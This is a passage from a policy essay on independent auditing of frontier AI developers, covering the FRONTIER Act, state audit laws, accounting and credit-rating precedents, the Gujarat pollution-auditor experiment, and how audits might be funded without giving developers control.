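Revocation matters so much because an IVO would have little else to fear. The bill makes licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. The only exception is for a death or serious injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, so a company that lost $5 billion in a cyberattack could not sue. Victims who can sue must prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that followed the rules cannot be guilty of it. The bill also prohibits an IVO from knowingly misrepresenting anything material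 in a report, but sets no fine. Some immunity is sensible, because a small audit firm could not pay for the damage from a pandemic and would struggle to find an insurer. But unless the regulations add milder penalties, the Under Secretary could punish an IVO only by revoking its licence, which would close the firm.

### One developer in both tiers

The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It sorts their developers by revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months, including that of affiliated companies.

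| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| AI spending | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside auditor | Any competent third party | A licensed IVO, as well as the third party |
| Main question | Did the developer follow its own safety framework? | Is the framework good enough, and does it work? |
| Frequency | Every year | At least every six months |

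Suppose the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and the first IVO got its licence that October. On 1 March 2028, a fictional developer named Larkfield passes $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years, and its revenue is $300 million. It has 90 days, until 30 May, to publish a safety framework and hire a compliance auditor.

The auditor might find that the framework promised bioweapon tests before every release and that Larkfield skipped them for one update. Larkfield would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. But the auditor would not have to assess how good the tests were, so Larkfield would pass if it had promised only easy tests and run them.

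On 1 July 2030 Larkfield's three-year revenue passes $5 billion, and its AI spending is $12 billion. It has until 29 September to retain an IVO, and it hires Tarn. Tarn must judge whether Larkfield's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. Its assessment must also cover models that Larkfield uses only internally.

Suppose Tarn finishes a critical report on 1 March 2031. It must send the report to Larkfield and the Under Secretary at the same time, so Larkfield cannot persuade Tarn to soften it before officials see it. Larkfield has until 15 March to tell Tarn what it will do about the recommendations. Tarn then has a week to give a signed opinion on whether those steps are enough. By 31 March, Larkfield must send the Under Secretary its own account, including Tarn's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the original report.

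A change to the model could make the report obsolete. If Tarn concluded in April that Larkfield's safeguards were no longer adequate, it would have seven days to say so in a supplemental report. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, including one to reproduce Tarn's findings. Officials who doubted a report could therefore have another IVO check it instead of running the tests themselves.

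The worst gap in the tiers is that audits apply only to developers that exceed both the revenue and the spending thresholds. A laboratory could spend $15 billion on a powerful model, sell nothing, and escape both kinds of audit. A laboratory with that budget is not small, though the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents the link to AI spending as a way to spare smaller innovators from red tape. Such a laboratory might also be especially worrying, because it would have no customers to notice a problem. The Under Secretary could not fix this, because the bill allows that office to raise the thresholds but not to lower them. If better methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing, Congress would have to act again.

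### What the states have enacted

Four state laws already deal with AI auditors, but only the one in Illinois requires a developer to hire one.

| Law | Signed | Main effect | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | Yearly outside audits for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | In force 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | 9 September 2026 | State criteria for designating IVOs | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
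| California AB 1405 | 9 September 2026 | Compulsory registration of AI auditors | Registry due by 1 January 2029; ban on unregistered auditors from that date |
| Virginia HB 797 | 2026 | A study of whether and how to license IVOs | Study due by 1 November 2026 |

The Illinois bill passed the state Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), although another law firm, Latham & Watkins (2026), gives the date as 7 July. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

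The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the developer choose its auditor and does not license auditors. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety. An accounting firm that had once hired such an expert as a consultant could arguably qualify. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

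The FRONTIER Act repeats much of this wording in its rules for compliance audits, so Congress may be able to see from Illinois how the bill's lower tier would work before deciding on it. Illinois gives the auditor a right to the necessary materials, and the federal bill would add a right to demand access to staff and systems. The laws would also cover slightly different companies. Larkfield, with $300 million of revenue over three years, would need an auditor under the federal bill but not in Illinois.

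Under California's SB 813, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces as enacted, the state's Government Operations Agency will decide what an auditor must show to be designated an IVO. Applicants must describe their methods and prove their qualifications. They may charge the companies they assess market rates but may not accept fees that depend on the findings. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO for reasons such as false statements, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity. Suspension is useful because it gives California an option between a warning and removal. Working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will advise the agency on standards.

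SB 813 does not require developers to hire an IVO. AB 1405 is stricter, but only towards auditors. From 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering, and the public will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Legislators weakened the bill's restriction on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit. An earlier version barred this for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so they could apply as soon as it ends.

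Illinois developers must begin hiring auditors on 1 January 2028, which is also California's deadline for publishing its criteria, so the first Illinois audits will probably come too early for developers to choose auditors from California's list. Virginia could add its own licence. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition expects legislators there to consider a licensing bill early in 2027. The Coalition campaigned for such laws and gave evidence for the California bills.

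The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers related to third-party audits of catastrophic risk. This would probably end the Illinois requirement, although lawyers could argue that a duty already in force is not "new". California's two laws might survive because they mostly regulate auditors. If a federal rule is at least as strict about audits as Illinois's own, Illinois will let developers comply with the federal rule instead.

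### Europe and Britain

The European Union relies on developers to choose qualified evaluators. Under its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, developers agree to have independent outside evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks. Evaluators must have expertise in the relevant risk and in testing models, maintain adequate information security, and agree to protect the developer's commercial secrets. No public authority licenses them. A developer may skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as a model already assessed, or if it searched early and found no suitable evaluator. The AI Act does have government-approved assessors, known as notified bodies, but they assess certain high-risk products, not general-purpose models.

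In its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* (2025), the UK government considered certifying individual professionals, certifying audit methods and accrediting firms. It chose to begin with professionals, and held back from accrediting firms partly because the standards for judging their work were immature. A consortium would write a code of ethics and a skills framework, which might later support a formal certificate. The government also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. Starting with individuals makes sense, but certifying them offers weak protection if the developer still chooses and pays their employer.

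### How the United States checks company auditors

The closest American precedent for licensing and accrediting private auditors is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created it in 2002 after frauds at Enron and other companies whose auditors had approved their accounts. Until then, accountants had largely reviewed each other. Like FINRA, the PCAOB is a private non-profit body, but the SEC appoints its members, and it oversees audit firms rather than the companies they audit.

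A firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a company listed in the United States. The application covers the firm's clients, fees, staff and legal troubles. Registration does not mean that the firm's audits are good.

The PCAOB inspects firms to check the quality of their audits, every year if they have more than 100 listed clients and at least once every three years if they are smaller. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and question the people who did the work. If a firm approved a company's sales figures, for instance, the inspectors look for the evidence it relied on. The PCAOB can fine a firm, restrict its work or revoke its registration.

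In 2021 the inspectors found that auditors had signed off without enough evidence in 34% of the audits they reviewed. The rate rose to 40% in 2022 and 46% in 2023, then fell to 39% in 2024. The four largest US firms did better, at 26% in 2023 and 20% in 2024. Inspectors tend to pick risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. A poorly supported audit also does not mean the accounts were wrong. But these firms had registered with a regulator, knew inspectors were coming, and worked under detailed standards that accountants had refined for decades. AI auditors will have no such standards at first and could easily do worse.

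The FRONTIER Act copies the PCAOB's entry requirement more fully than its inspections. The Under Secretary would receive every assessment report and could see the supporting materials or order a repeat assessment, but the bill does not require regular inspections of IVOs. An understaffed office might therefore examine Tarn closely once, when it applied, and afterwards read only what Tarn chose to write. This would repeat, in the oversight of auditors, the mistake that FINRA's examiners made with Madoff. A better bill would require officials to pick a few of each IVO's assessments every year and check the raw test results.

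The PCAOB's history also shows that auditors will try to game such checks. KPMG, one of the four largest firms, hired people from the PCAOB, used leaked information about which of its audits the inspectors planned to review, and went back over the paperwork for those audits. In 2019 it agreed to pay the SEC a $50 million penalty. An AI supervisor would have to keep secret which assessments it plans to review, and should restrict its staff from moving to the firms they inspect.

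### Nothing settled to accredit against

Critics of licensing object that officials would be approving auditors before anyone agrees on what a good audit is. According to Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that AB 1405 was premature for this reason, and that a registry without clear standards would "breed distrust". The Chamber represents companies that would face the audits, but Britain's caution about accrediting firms suggests the problem is real.

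King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, sees the lack of fixed standards as a strength of the FRONTIER Act. Congress would license organisations that could change their methods, instead of writing technical rules into a statute that would soon be out of date. He is right that Congress would be bad at choosing bioweapon benchmarks. But somebody still has to decide how safe a model must be, and the bill sets a very loose test for this. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of both.

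Suppose Tarn expects a model to bring $20 billion of benefits, and puts the chance that it enables a pandemic costing $1 trillion at 1%. The expected loss is

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion,

so the model passes. Another IVO puts the chance at 3%, which makes the expected loss $30 billion, and the model fails. Nobody has data good enough to show which of them is right. The test also lets a more useful model be more dangerous, so a developer could pass by raising its estimate of the benefits instead of improving its safeguards.

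The objection is much weaker against a compliance audit. An auditor doesn't need to know how much risk society should accept to check whether a developer ran the tests it promised. Officials can also judge whether an audit firm has secure computers, qualified staff and no shares in its clients. They could reasonably license firms on that basis now and, for some years, treat the firms' opinions on overall safety as informed guesses.

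### A few auditors for a few developers

Even with good standards, there may not be enough good firms. An independent verification organization (IVO) needs people who could earn far more working for a developer, and the requirement that it be independent of the AI industry excludes some of the best. Subcontracting would help, because a large audit firm could supply the lawyers and project managers and hire a small laboratory for the biology.

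The FRONTIER Act's deadline does not handle a shortage of IVOs well. Very large developers must retain an IVO within a year of the first licence going to one "with capacity to accept an engagement". If the Under Secretary licensed no IVOs, this duty would never take effect. If the first licensed IVO could take only one client, the one-year deadline would still apply to every very large developer, and some might break the law because they had nobody to hire. The bill requires the Government Accountability Office to report each year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs, which would reveal a shortage but not increase the supply.

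A shortage of auditors would also make it hard to revoke a licence. The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts, as proof that one scandal can destroy an auditor. But Andersen's collapse left only four very large accounting firms. When prosecutors had a case against KPMG over illegal tax shelters in 2005, they settled for a deferred prosecution and a $456 million payment, partly because another collapse would have left only three. If three IVOs served six developers, revoking one licence could leave two developers without an auditor, so the Under Secretary would be tempted to overlook all but the worst failures.

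### Shopping for a lenient auditor

Fathom supports the FRONTIER Act because it would create a competitive market of verifiers. Competition could lower prices and produce better tests. But Larkfield is the customer, and it may prefer an IVO that is quick, cheap and easily satisfied. It could interview three licensed firms, learn how each would test for bioweapon risk, and hire the one with the easiest test. The public would see nothing wrong, because all three firms would be licensed.

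In theory, an IVO that approved bad models would lose its licence when they failed. But catastrophes are rare, so this could take a very long time. Suppose a lenient IVO has three clients, and each client's models have a 1% chance every year of a failure serious enough to cost the IVO its licence. If the risks are independent, the chance that it gets through ten years without one is

0.99³⁰ ≈ 74%.

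A strict IVO that halved the risk would have about an 86% chance of a perfect record after a decade. The strict and lenient firms would therefore most likely both have perfect records, and the lenient one would probably have won more clients. Officials would have to recheck assessments to detect leniency, because waiting for failures would not reveal it.

An IVO could also apply to the most lenient regulator. If Virginia issued licences more freely than California, firms would get the Virginia licence and advertise it everywhere. States could prevent this by refusing to recognise each other's licences, but honest firms would then face more paperwork. A single federal licence would stop IVOs from choosing between state regulators, but developers could still choose their IVO unless a clearinghouse assigned auditors.

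### Mistaking a licence for proof of safety

Customers may not distinguish between a licensed auditor, a good audit and a safe model. Accountants have long had a similar problem, which they call the expectation gap. Investors often think an audit will catch any fraud, but auditors promise only reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material errors.

The politics of these laws will probably widen the gap. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes SB 813 as a first-in-the-nation framework for assessing AI's risks. A reader could easily conclude that California now has somebody assessing AI models, though the law does not require anyone to. But the law does require the agency to publish a prominent statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system, and a developer that has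 passed an audit can still lose in court.

Regulating how developers advertise their audits would do more good than a disclaimer on a state website, which few people will see. Developers will have every reason to mention their licensed auditor in advertisements. Those that do could be required to state which version of the model was audited, when, for which risks, and how much the auditor accepted without checking, which could be expressed using Brundage and colleagues' four levels. A hospital choosing a model could then see, for example, that the audit covered last spring's version, tested only its resistance to bioweapon requests, and did not assess its medical advice.

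## Paying for audits without giving the payer control

A licensed auditor can still depend on the company it audits for its income. Under the White House accord, each of the six signatories (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, according to Stan) is to hire its own auditor. An audit's funding is independent if whoever pays for it cannot reward a favourable finding or punish an unfavourable one. Most of the money for audits will probably come from the AI industry, because few others could afford them. The proposals therefore differ mainly in how much control they leave with the payer.

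### Four powers that come with the bill

A developer that hires its own auditor usually chooses the auditor, negotiates the fee, decides whether to renew the contract and has some say over what the public reads. Each of these powers can bias the findings even when everyone involved is honest.

Suppose a developer asks three licensed firms how likely its new model is to cause a catastrophe. The evidence is thin, so they sincerely disagree. One puts the yearly risk at 1%, another at 2%, and the strictest at 6%. The developer finds the first firm's reasoning the most convincing, as most people in its position would, and hires it. Without anyone lying, the public gets an estimate of 1% when the average of the three was 3%.

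The fee determines how thorough the audit is. For $2 million, a firm might have biologists probe the model for two months. For $300,000, it might read Larkfield's own test results and interview a few staff. Both reports could truthfully state that the auditor found no serious weakness. The international ethics code for accountants, in IESBA's *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021), treats a client's pressure to cut the fee as a possible threat to independence. It also treats large, long-unpaid fees as a possible threat, because they are in effect a loan from the auditor to the client.

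The power to renew the contract matters most in borderline cases. If Larkfield provides half of Tarn's income, Tarn's staff know that some of their colleagues would lose their jobs if the contract ended. When a worrying test result could reflect either a real danger or a badly worded question, they have a reason to favour the second explanation, and may not notice that they are doing it.

Companies can have some control over what an auditor publishes even if they pay it nothing. The non-profit evaluator METR takes no money from AI companies, but its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the need for good working relationships with them affected the exercise's design. For example, METR offered the companies a "silent exit option", apparently a way to drop out without publicity. The published report leaves out some details that supported its main claims, and it does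 not flag every omission. METR did keep the final say, since it sent the companies a draft a week before publication as notice, not for approval. But the pressure came from the companies' control over access, so changing METR's funding would not have removed it.

A statute or contract therefore has to include a separate rule on publication, whoever pays. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking that evaluators have full editorial control. It also asks that payment not depend on the findings, and that developers neither own their evaluators nor give them significant other business. These are good conditions, but a developer could meet all of them and still choose its evaluator, negotiate the fee and hire a different evaluator the next year.

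### A field experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on what happens when the payer loses these powers comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court began requiring highly polluting plants to hire certified auditors, who visited three times a year, measured the air and water, and reported to the state pollution regulator. The system had several safeguards that now appear in AI bills. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

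These safeguards did not work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (then about $480) for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the plants stayed in the ordinary system. The researchers randomly put the other half into a reformed one:

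- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the re-checks most closely earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

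Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants in the ordinary system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution in both groups.

| Out of every 100 readings | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, according to auditors | About 85 | About 67 |
| Within the legal limit, according to re-checks | About 56 | About 62 |
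| Difference | About 29 | About 5 |

In the ordinary system, about 44 of every 100 readings should have failed, but auditors passed roughly 29 of those 44. The reform cut this false reporting by about 80%. The problem was worst for airborne particles, where auditors in the ordinary system reported 7% of plants over the limit and re-checks found 59%. Most of the invented readings were just under the limit, where they looked plausible and attracted little attention.

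Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully in the reformed one, so the reform did not work simply by attracting more honest firms. This is encouraging because some psychologists have suggested that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot remain impartial, however hard they try. The plants responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants.

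### Funding or re-checking?

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, so they cannot say how much each contributed to the improvement. They think the changes depend on each other. A plant could bribe its assigned auditor if nobody re-checked the audits, and auditors known for leniency would still get more work if they were not assigned at random.

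Some weaker evidence about the separate parts of the reform mostly favours re-checking. When accuracy pay began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported in the reformed system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. This compares years rather than randomly assigned groups, so something else could have changed at the same time. Accuracy pay also needs re-checks to measure the accuracy it rewards.

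In the ordinary system, where plants chose and paid their auditors, auditors became more accurate after a surprise re-check at one of their plants. This is the closest the study comes to testing re-checks alone, and the researchers call the result tentative. The study has no similar evidence on central payment alone. Higher fees alone are an unlikely explanation, because taking real readings instead of inventing them would have cost an average auditor about 26,000 rupees more and brought in only 21,000 more in fees.

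The experiment also did not test a levy. The researchers raised the money for the central pool, so plants in the reformed system got their audits free and had no payment to resent or withhold.

Re-checking audits will be harder in AI. In Gujarat, an engineering college could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same equipment. Somebody could similarly repeat a bioweapon test on the same version of a model, with the same questions and safeguards, and compare the scores. But much of an AI auditor's report would be judgements, such as whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, and a second auditor's disagreement would not prove that the first had been lenient. An AI scheme that copied the central payment without a way to repeat the tests would leave out the half of the Gujarat reform with more evidence behind it.

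### Credit ratings before 2008

Nguyen and colleagues consider credit ratings the closest analogy to AI companies paying their own evaluators. A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors used to buy ratings by subscription, but in the 1970s rating agencies began to charge bond issuers. Under this issuer-pays system, the agencies gave their highest ratings to many mortgage securities that were risky and collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis.

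In the early 1970s the credit rating agency Moody's charged bond issuers, while its rival Standard & Poor's still charged investors. The economists Jiang, Stanford and Xie found in 2012 that Moody's had rated the same bonds higher on average, and that the gap disappeared once Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974. They found that Standard & Poor's had raised its ratings mainly for bonds that brought larger fees or came from weaker borrowers.

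Duflo and colleagues cite two other studies from 2011. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities made by pooling other debts. A surveillance team at the agency made more accurate judgements than the team that worked closer to the agency's business interests, and the difference between the teams predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one that issuers paid and one that investors paid. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

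All of this suggests that the payer has influence, though none of it involved random assignment, and the crisis had other causes. The agencies' models badly underestimated how many homeowners could default at once, and an agency with no conflict of interest could have made the same mistake. Investors are not neutral payers either, because those who already own a bond do not want it downgraded.

A bank with a new security could show it to several rating agencies, hear their preliminary views, and pay only the one whose rating it used. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement under which the agencies would collect fees up front. This reform is relevant to AI because Larkfield could shop for an auditor in the same way without breaking a ban on fees that depend on the result, such as the one in Illinois. The fee would stay the same, and only the choice of auditor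 would depend on the expected result. A better rule would require a developer to pay every firm that gives it a preliminary view and to publish the firms' names.

### Who holds the powers under each arrangement

| Source of money | Who chooses the auditor | Who sets the fee | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fees, with a limit on dependence | The developer | The developer and auditor, by negotiation | The developer, or the limit itself |
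| Pooled fees with assigned auditors | The clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | The clearinghouse, or developers if they can leave the pool |
| Levy on developers or compute providers | The auditing body, which may use its own staff | A formula in law | The supervisor, through the budget |
| Philanthropy | The evaluator, if the developer agrees | Donors, through the size of their grants | Donors, or developers by refusing access |
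| Public money | A government agency | Congress and the agency | Congress and the agency |

### Limiting dependence on one client

The accountants' code accepts that clients normally pay their auditors, but tries to limit how much a firm depends on any one client. If a listed company or other public-interest client provides more than 15% of an audit firm's total fees for two years running, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review its work before it gives its opinion, and must arrange the review if it would reduce the threat to the firm's independence. After five such years, the firm must stop auditing that client. For other clients, the threshold is 30% over five years, and exceeding it leads only to outside reviews. Fees for consulting and all other services count, so a firm cannot avoid the limits by relabelling its work.

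Frontier AI may have too few companies for this rule to work. An auditor whose only clients were the six companies in the White House accord would exceed the limit with at least one of them, because six clients at 15% each would provide only 90% of its income. Large accounting firms with thousands of other clients could comply most easily, but they have less experience of testing models than small specialists do.

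IESBA allows an exception to the five-year rule if a regulatory or professional body agrees that keeping the auditor is in the public interest, such as when the client has no realistic alternative. In AI, the exception might apply to nearly everyone. British rules offer a more useful model for small firms. According to ICAEW's *Fee dependency limits*, a new practice may exceed the 15% limit for up to two years with certain smaller clients, as long as an outsider reviews each audit before the report comes out. A similar rule for AI could give specialist firms several years to find more clients while outsiders review their audits.

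A firm that meets the limit can still have a conflict of interest in one of its offices. If Larkfield provides 3% of a large firm's fees but 80% of the fees in its AI office, the people who write the report depend heavily on Larkfield. The accountants' code covers this problem for individual partners and offices but sets no percentage for them. An AI rule should set one, because a firm's AI work will probably be done by one small office.

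### Pooling the fees and assigning the auditors

A clearinghouse would also take away the developer's choice of auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal one that would accredit the auditors too. This is the closest AI proposal to the Gujarat reform, though re-checks were as much a part of that reform as assigning auditors.

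The clearinghouse's main weakness is that participation would be voluntary. Developers could stay out if they expected a harsh report, or leave after receiving one. The clearinghouse would then have a conflict of interest similar to the auditor's, because its income would depend on keeping developers in the pool. Even if it never pressured an auditor, it could quietly assign strict ones less often. Requiring every frontier developer to pay, whether or not it used the clearinghouse, would remove most of this incentive.

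Neutral assignment also needs several firms to choose from. If only two could run a serious bioweapon test, Larkfield could easily guess which was coming and could hire away the best people from both. A federal clearinghouse would also shift the power to choose the auditor from the developer to the government. The Federation of American Scientists itself warns that recent Supreme Court decisions expose agencies to more partisan influence, and an administration that disliked a developer could have the harshest auditor sent to it. Random assignment among qualified firms, with a public record of each draw, would make it harder for either the developer or the government to steer the choice.

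Another version of the pool would keep the government out. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that an independent non-profit run the fund, partly to avoid the antitrust problems that can arise when competitors pool their money. It cites the AI Safety Fund, which the independent Meridian Institute managed at first. The plan also calls for a list of approved evaluation methods, developed with input from industry, academia and non-profits. Developers know a lot about testing, so their advice would be useful, but if they could keep difficult tests off the list, having somebody else pick the auditor would do little to limit their control over the audit.

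### A levy, and who should owe it

A compulsory levy set by a formula could fund either a single FINRA-style body or a clearinghouse's pool. As with the British advertising levy, the payer would owe the same amount whatever the auditor found.

How the cost is divided among developers still matters. Equal shares would be simple but hard on the smallest developer. A charge based on revenue would miss a laboratory that sells nothing, as would the FRONTIER Act's thresholds. A charge based on computing power would match each developer's need for auditing somewhat better, though developers would have a reason to underreport their use.

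Thomas would charge the companies that provide computing power instead, and expects them to pass the cost on to everyone who uses it. The levy would then also cover foreign and open-weight models that run on American computers, and no single developer would have as much leverage over the budget. The law would set upper and lower limits on the levy as a percentage of spending on computing, and the auditing body would set its own budget within them, subject to the supervisor's approval. Without the lower limit, a hostile supervisor could cut off the body's funding by rejecting its budgets.

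The proposal works less well where the provider and the developer are the same company. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so there is no outside supplier to bill and no invoice on which to base the charge. If the levy covered only computing that one company sold to another, the largest developers could partly avoid it while start-ups that rent their computers paid in full. The law would have to put a price on internal use. It would also have to avoid charging twice, once when a cloud company buys chips and again when it rents them out. Finally, it would have to specify whether the levy applies to computing unrelated to AI, such as servers a hospital rents for its payroll.

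### An illustration with $450 million

Suppose an auditing body employs 300 technical staff at Thomas's benchmark of $1 million each. Add 50% for overheads, such as offices, secure computers and lawyers. The staff numbers and the overheads are invented, but they give a sense of scale:

300 × $1 million × 1.5 = $450 million a year.

This is a little over a third of FINRA's planned operating expenses for 2026. If six developers shared it, the way it was split would affect both how much each paid and how much power each had over the auditing body.

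| Division of the $450 million | Largest payer owes | The other five owe, on average | Staff the body could not afford if the largest payer withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $75 million | $75 million | 50 |
| By use of computing power, with the largest payer at 35% | $157.5 million | $58.5 million | 105 |

Charging by computing power is arguably fairer, but it more than doubles the damage that one company can do by withholding its fees. Suppose the body fails the largest payer's new model, and the company disputes its bill in court and pays nothing in the meantime. The body would lose more than a third of its staff unless it had savings or the other five companies paid 54% more. Those companies would certainly object, and they might start to wish that the body had been more lenient.

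A reserve of $157.5 million would cover one year of this, and covering a two-year lawsuit would take $315 million. A 10% surcharge would raise $45 million a year, enough to reach the smaller sum in three and a half years and the larger in seven. An AI body would start without a reserve like FINRA's, so it would need a loan or a one-off payment. It would also help to collect each year's levy in advance and to require companies to pay before disputing the bill, as tax authorities often do.

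A reserve gives much less protection against several payers acting together. If developers that owed 60% of the levy all withheld it, the body would lose $270 million a year, and a reserve of $157.5 million would cover the shortfall for about seven months. Only a quickly enforced legal duty to pay would protect the body against that.

The charge on compute providers looks small by comparison. A 0.1% levy on $450 billion of spending would raise $450 million. If the law defined computing more narrowly and the levy covered only $300 billion, raising the same amount would require a rate of 0.15%. Thomas gives no figures for his limits, but if Congress set them at 0.08% and 0.12%, the maximum rate would raise $360 million from $300 billion of spending, leaving the body $90 million short. That might happen just after a crash in AI investment, when developers would have the strongest reasons to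 economise on safety. Congress could reduce this risk by setting the lower limit in dollars as well as in percentages.

### How evaluators pay their bills now

None of these levies or pools exists yet, so evaluators rely mostly on donations, investment and contracts. METR is funded by donors, including foundations and wealthy individuals, and by the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It now refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Barnes, who heads METR, had earlier written that it was open to such donations if they made up less than half of its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers.

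METR does accept a large amount of free access to the companies' models, which Barnes rightly counted among its conflicting incentives. An evaluator that had to pay full price for every test would run fewer of them, so a developer that withdrew free access would in effect be cutting the evaluator's budget. A levy could pay for this access too, at a price the developer did not set.

Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their users, used to depend on philanthropy, including a grant of about $2.2 million described in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support*. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue a social mission as well as profit. Apollo Research (2026) says the company had raised money from venture investors to build products that monitor AI agents, and that philanthropists would still fund some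 of its research. It reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission first.

The new money may let Apollo grow faster than donations would. But Apollo evaluates frontier developers' models and also hopes to sell its products to companies at the frontier of building or using AI agents. If a developer became a large customer of the monitoring business, Apollo would probably fail to meet the AI Evaluator Forum's condition on other significant business. A separate product team helps, but the same shareholders would gain or lose from both teams' work, and the other two directors could outvote the one independent director.

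Other organisations have a mixture of donors. AVERI, which Miles Brundage founded to promote frontier AI audits, had raised $7.5 million of its $13 million goal by January 2026, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Its funders included employees of AI laboratories and an AI insurance company, which would benefit from better information about risk. The research group FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that it had secured more than $30 million from several funders.

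Epoch AI, which runs benchmarks and tracks AI progress, depends heavily on one donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) in October 2026, after one of $8.5 million in April 2025 and several smaller ones. The same foundation also supported Apollo. Donors do not usually have a product they want an evaluator to pass, so depending on one is less worrying than depending on a developer. But several evaluators could lose funding at once if a single foundation changed its priorities.

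### What philanthropy and taxes can cover

Philanthropy has paid for most independent testing so far, which leaves developers no fee to negotiate. But it is far too small to fund compulsory audits at the salaries Thomas expects. At $1.5 million per person, including overheads, Epoch AI's $22.7 million grant would employ 15 people for a year. Organisations funded this way pay less than that, but Barnes wrote that fundraising limited METR's hiring to some degree because AI companies offered much higher pay.

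Donors can also damage an evaluator's reputation for neutrality. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and has long funded work on AI risk. An evaluator whose donors mostly believe that AI could cause a catastrophe may choose to study the most alarming questions. Such ties do not show that a particular test was wrong, but they give a developer that dislikes the result an easy way to dismiss it. Money from people who disagree about AI would protect an evaluator better than a larger gift from its usual donors.

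Public funding would mean that auditors don't depend on developers or donors for money, and METR's British and European income shows that governments can buy evaluations from outsiders. But governments have interests of their own. A government may want a model for its armed forces, want its national champion to beat a foreign rival, or hold a grudge against a particular company. Congress could also cut the budget in any year, which is why Thomas prefers a levy. A multi-year appropriation would reduce the budget risk, but it would do little about these conflicts of interest unless the evaluator could publish without the government's permission.

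### Paying for the equipment but not the standards

Nguyen and colleagues would keep industry money out of defining "safe" but let companies pay for shared testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that maintains AI benchmarks. This looks affordable. At the rate used above, twenty specialists writing standards would cost $30 million a year, which foundations or a modest government appropriation could cover. The companies could pay the much larger bill for computers and laboratories.

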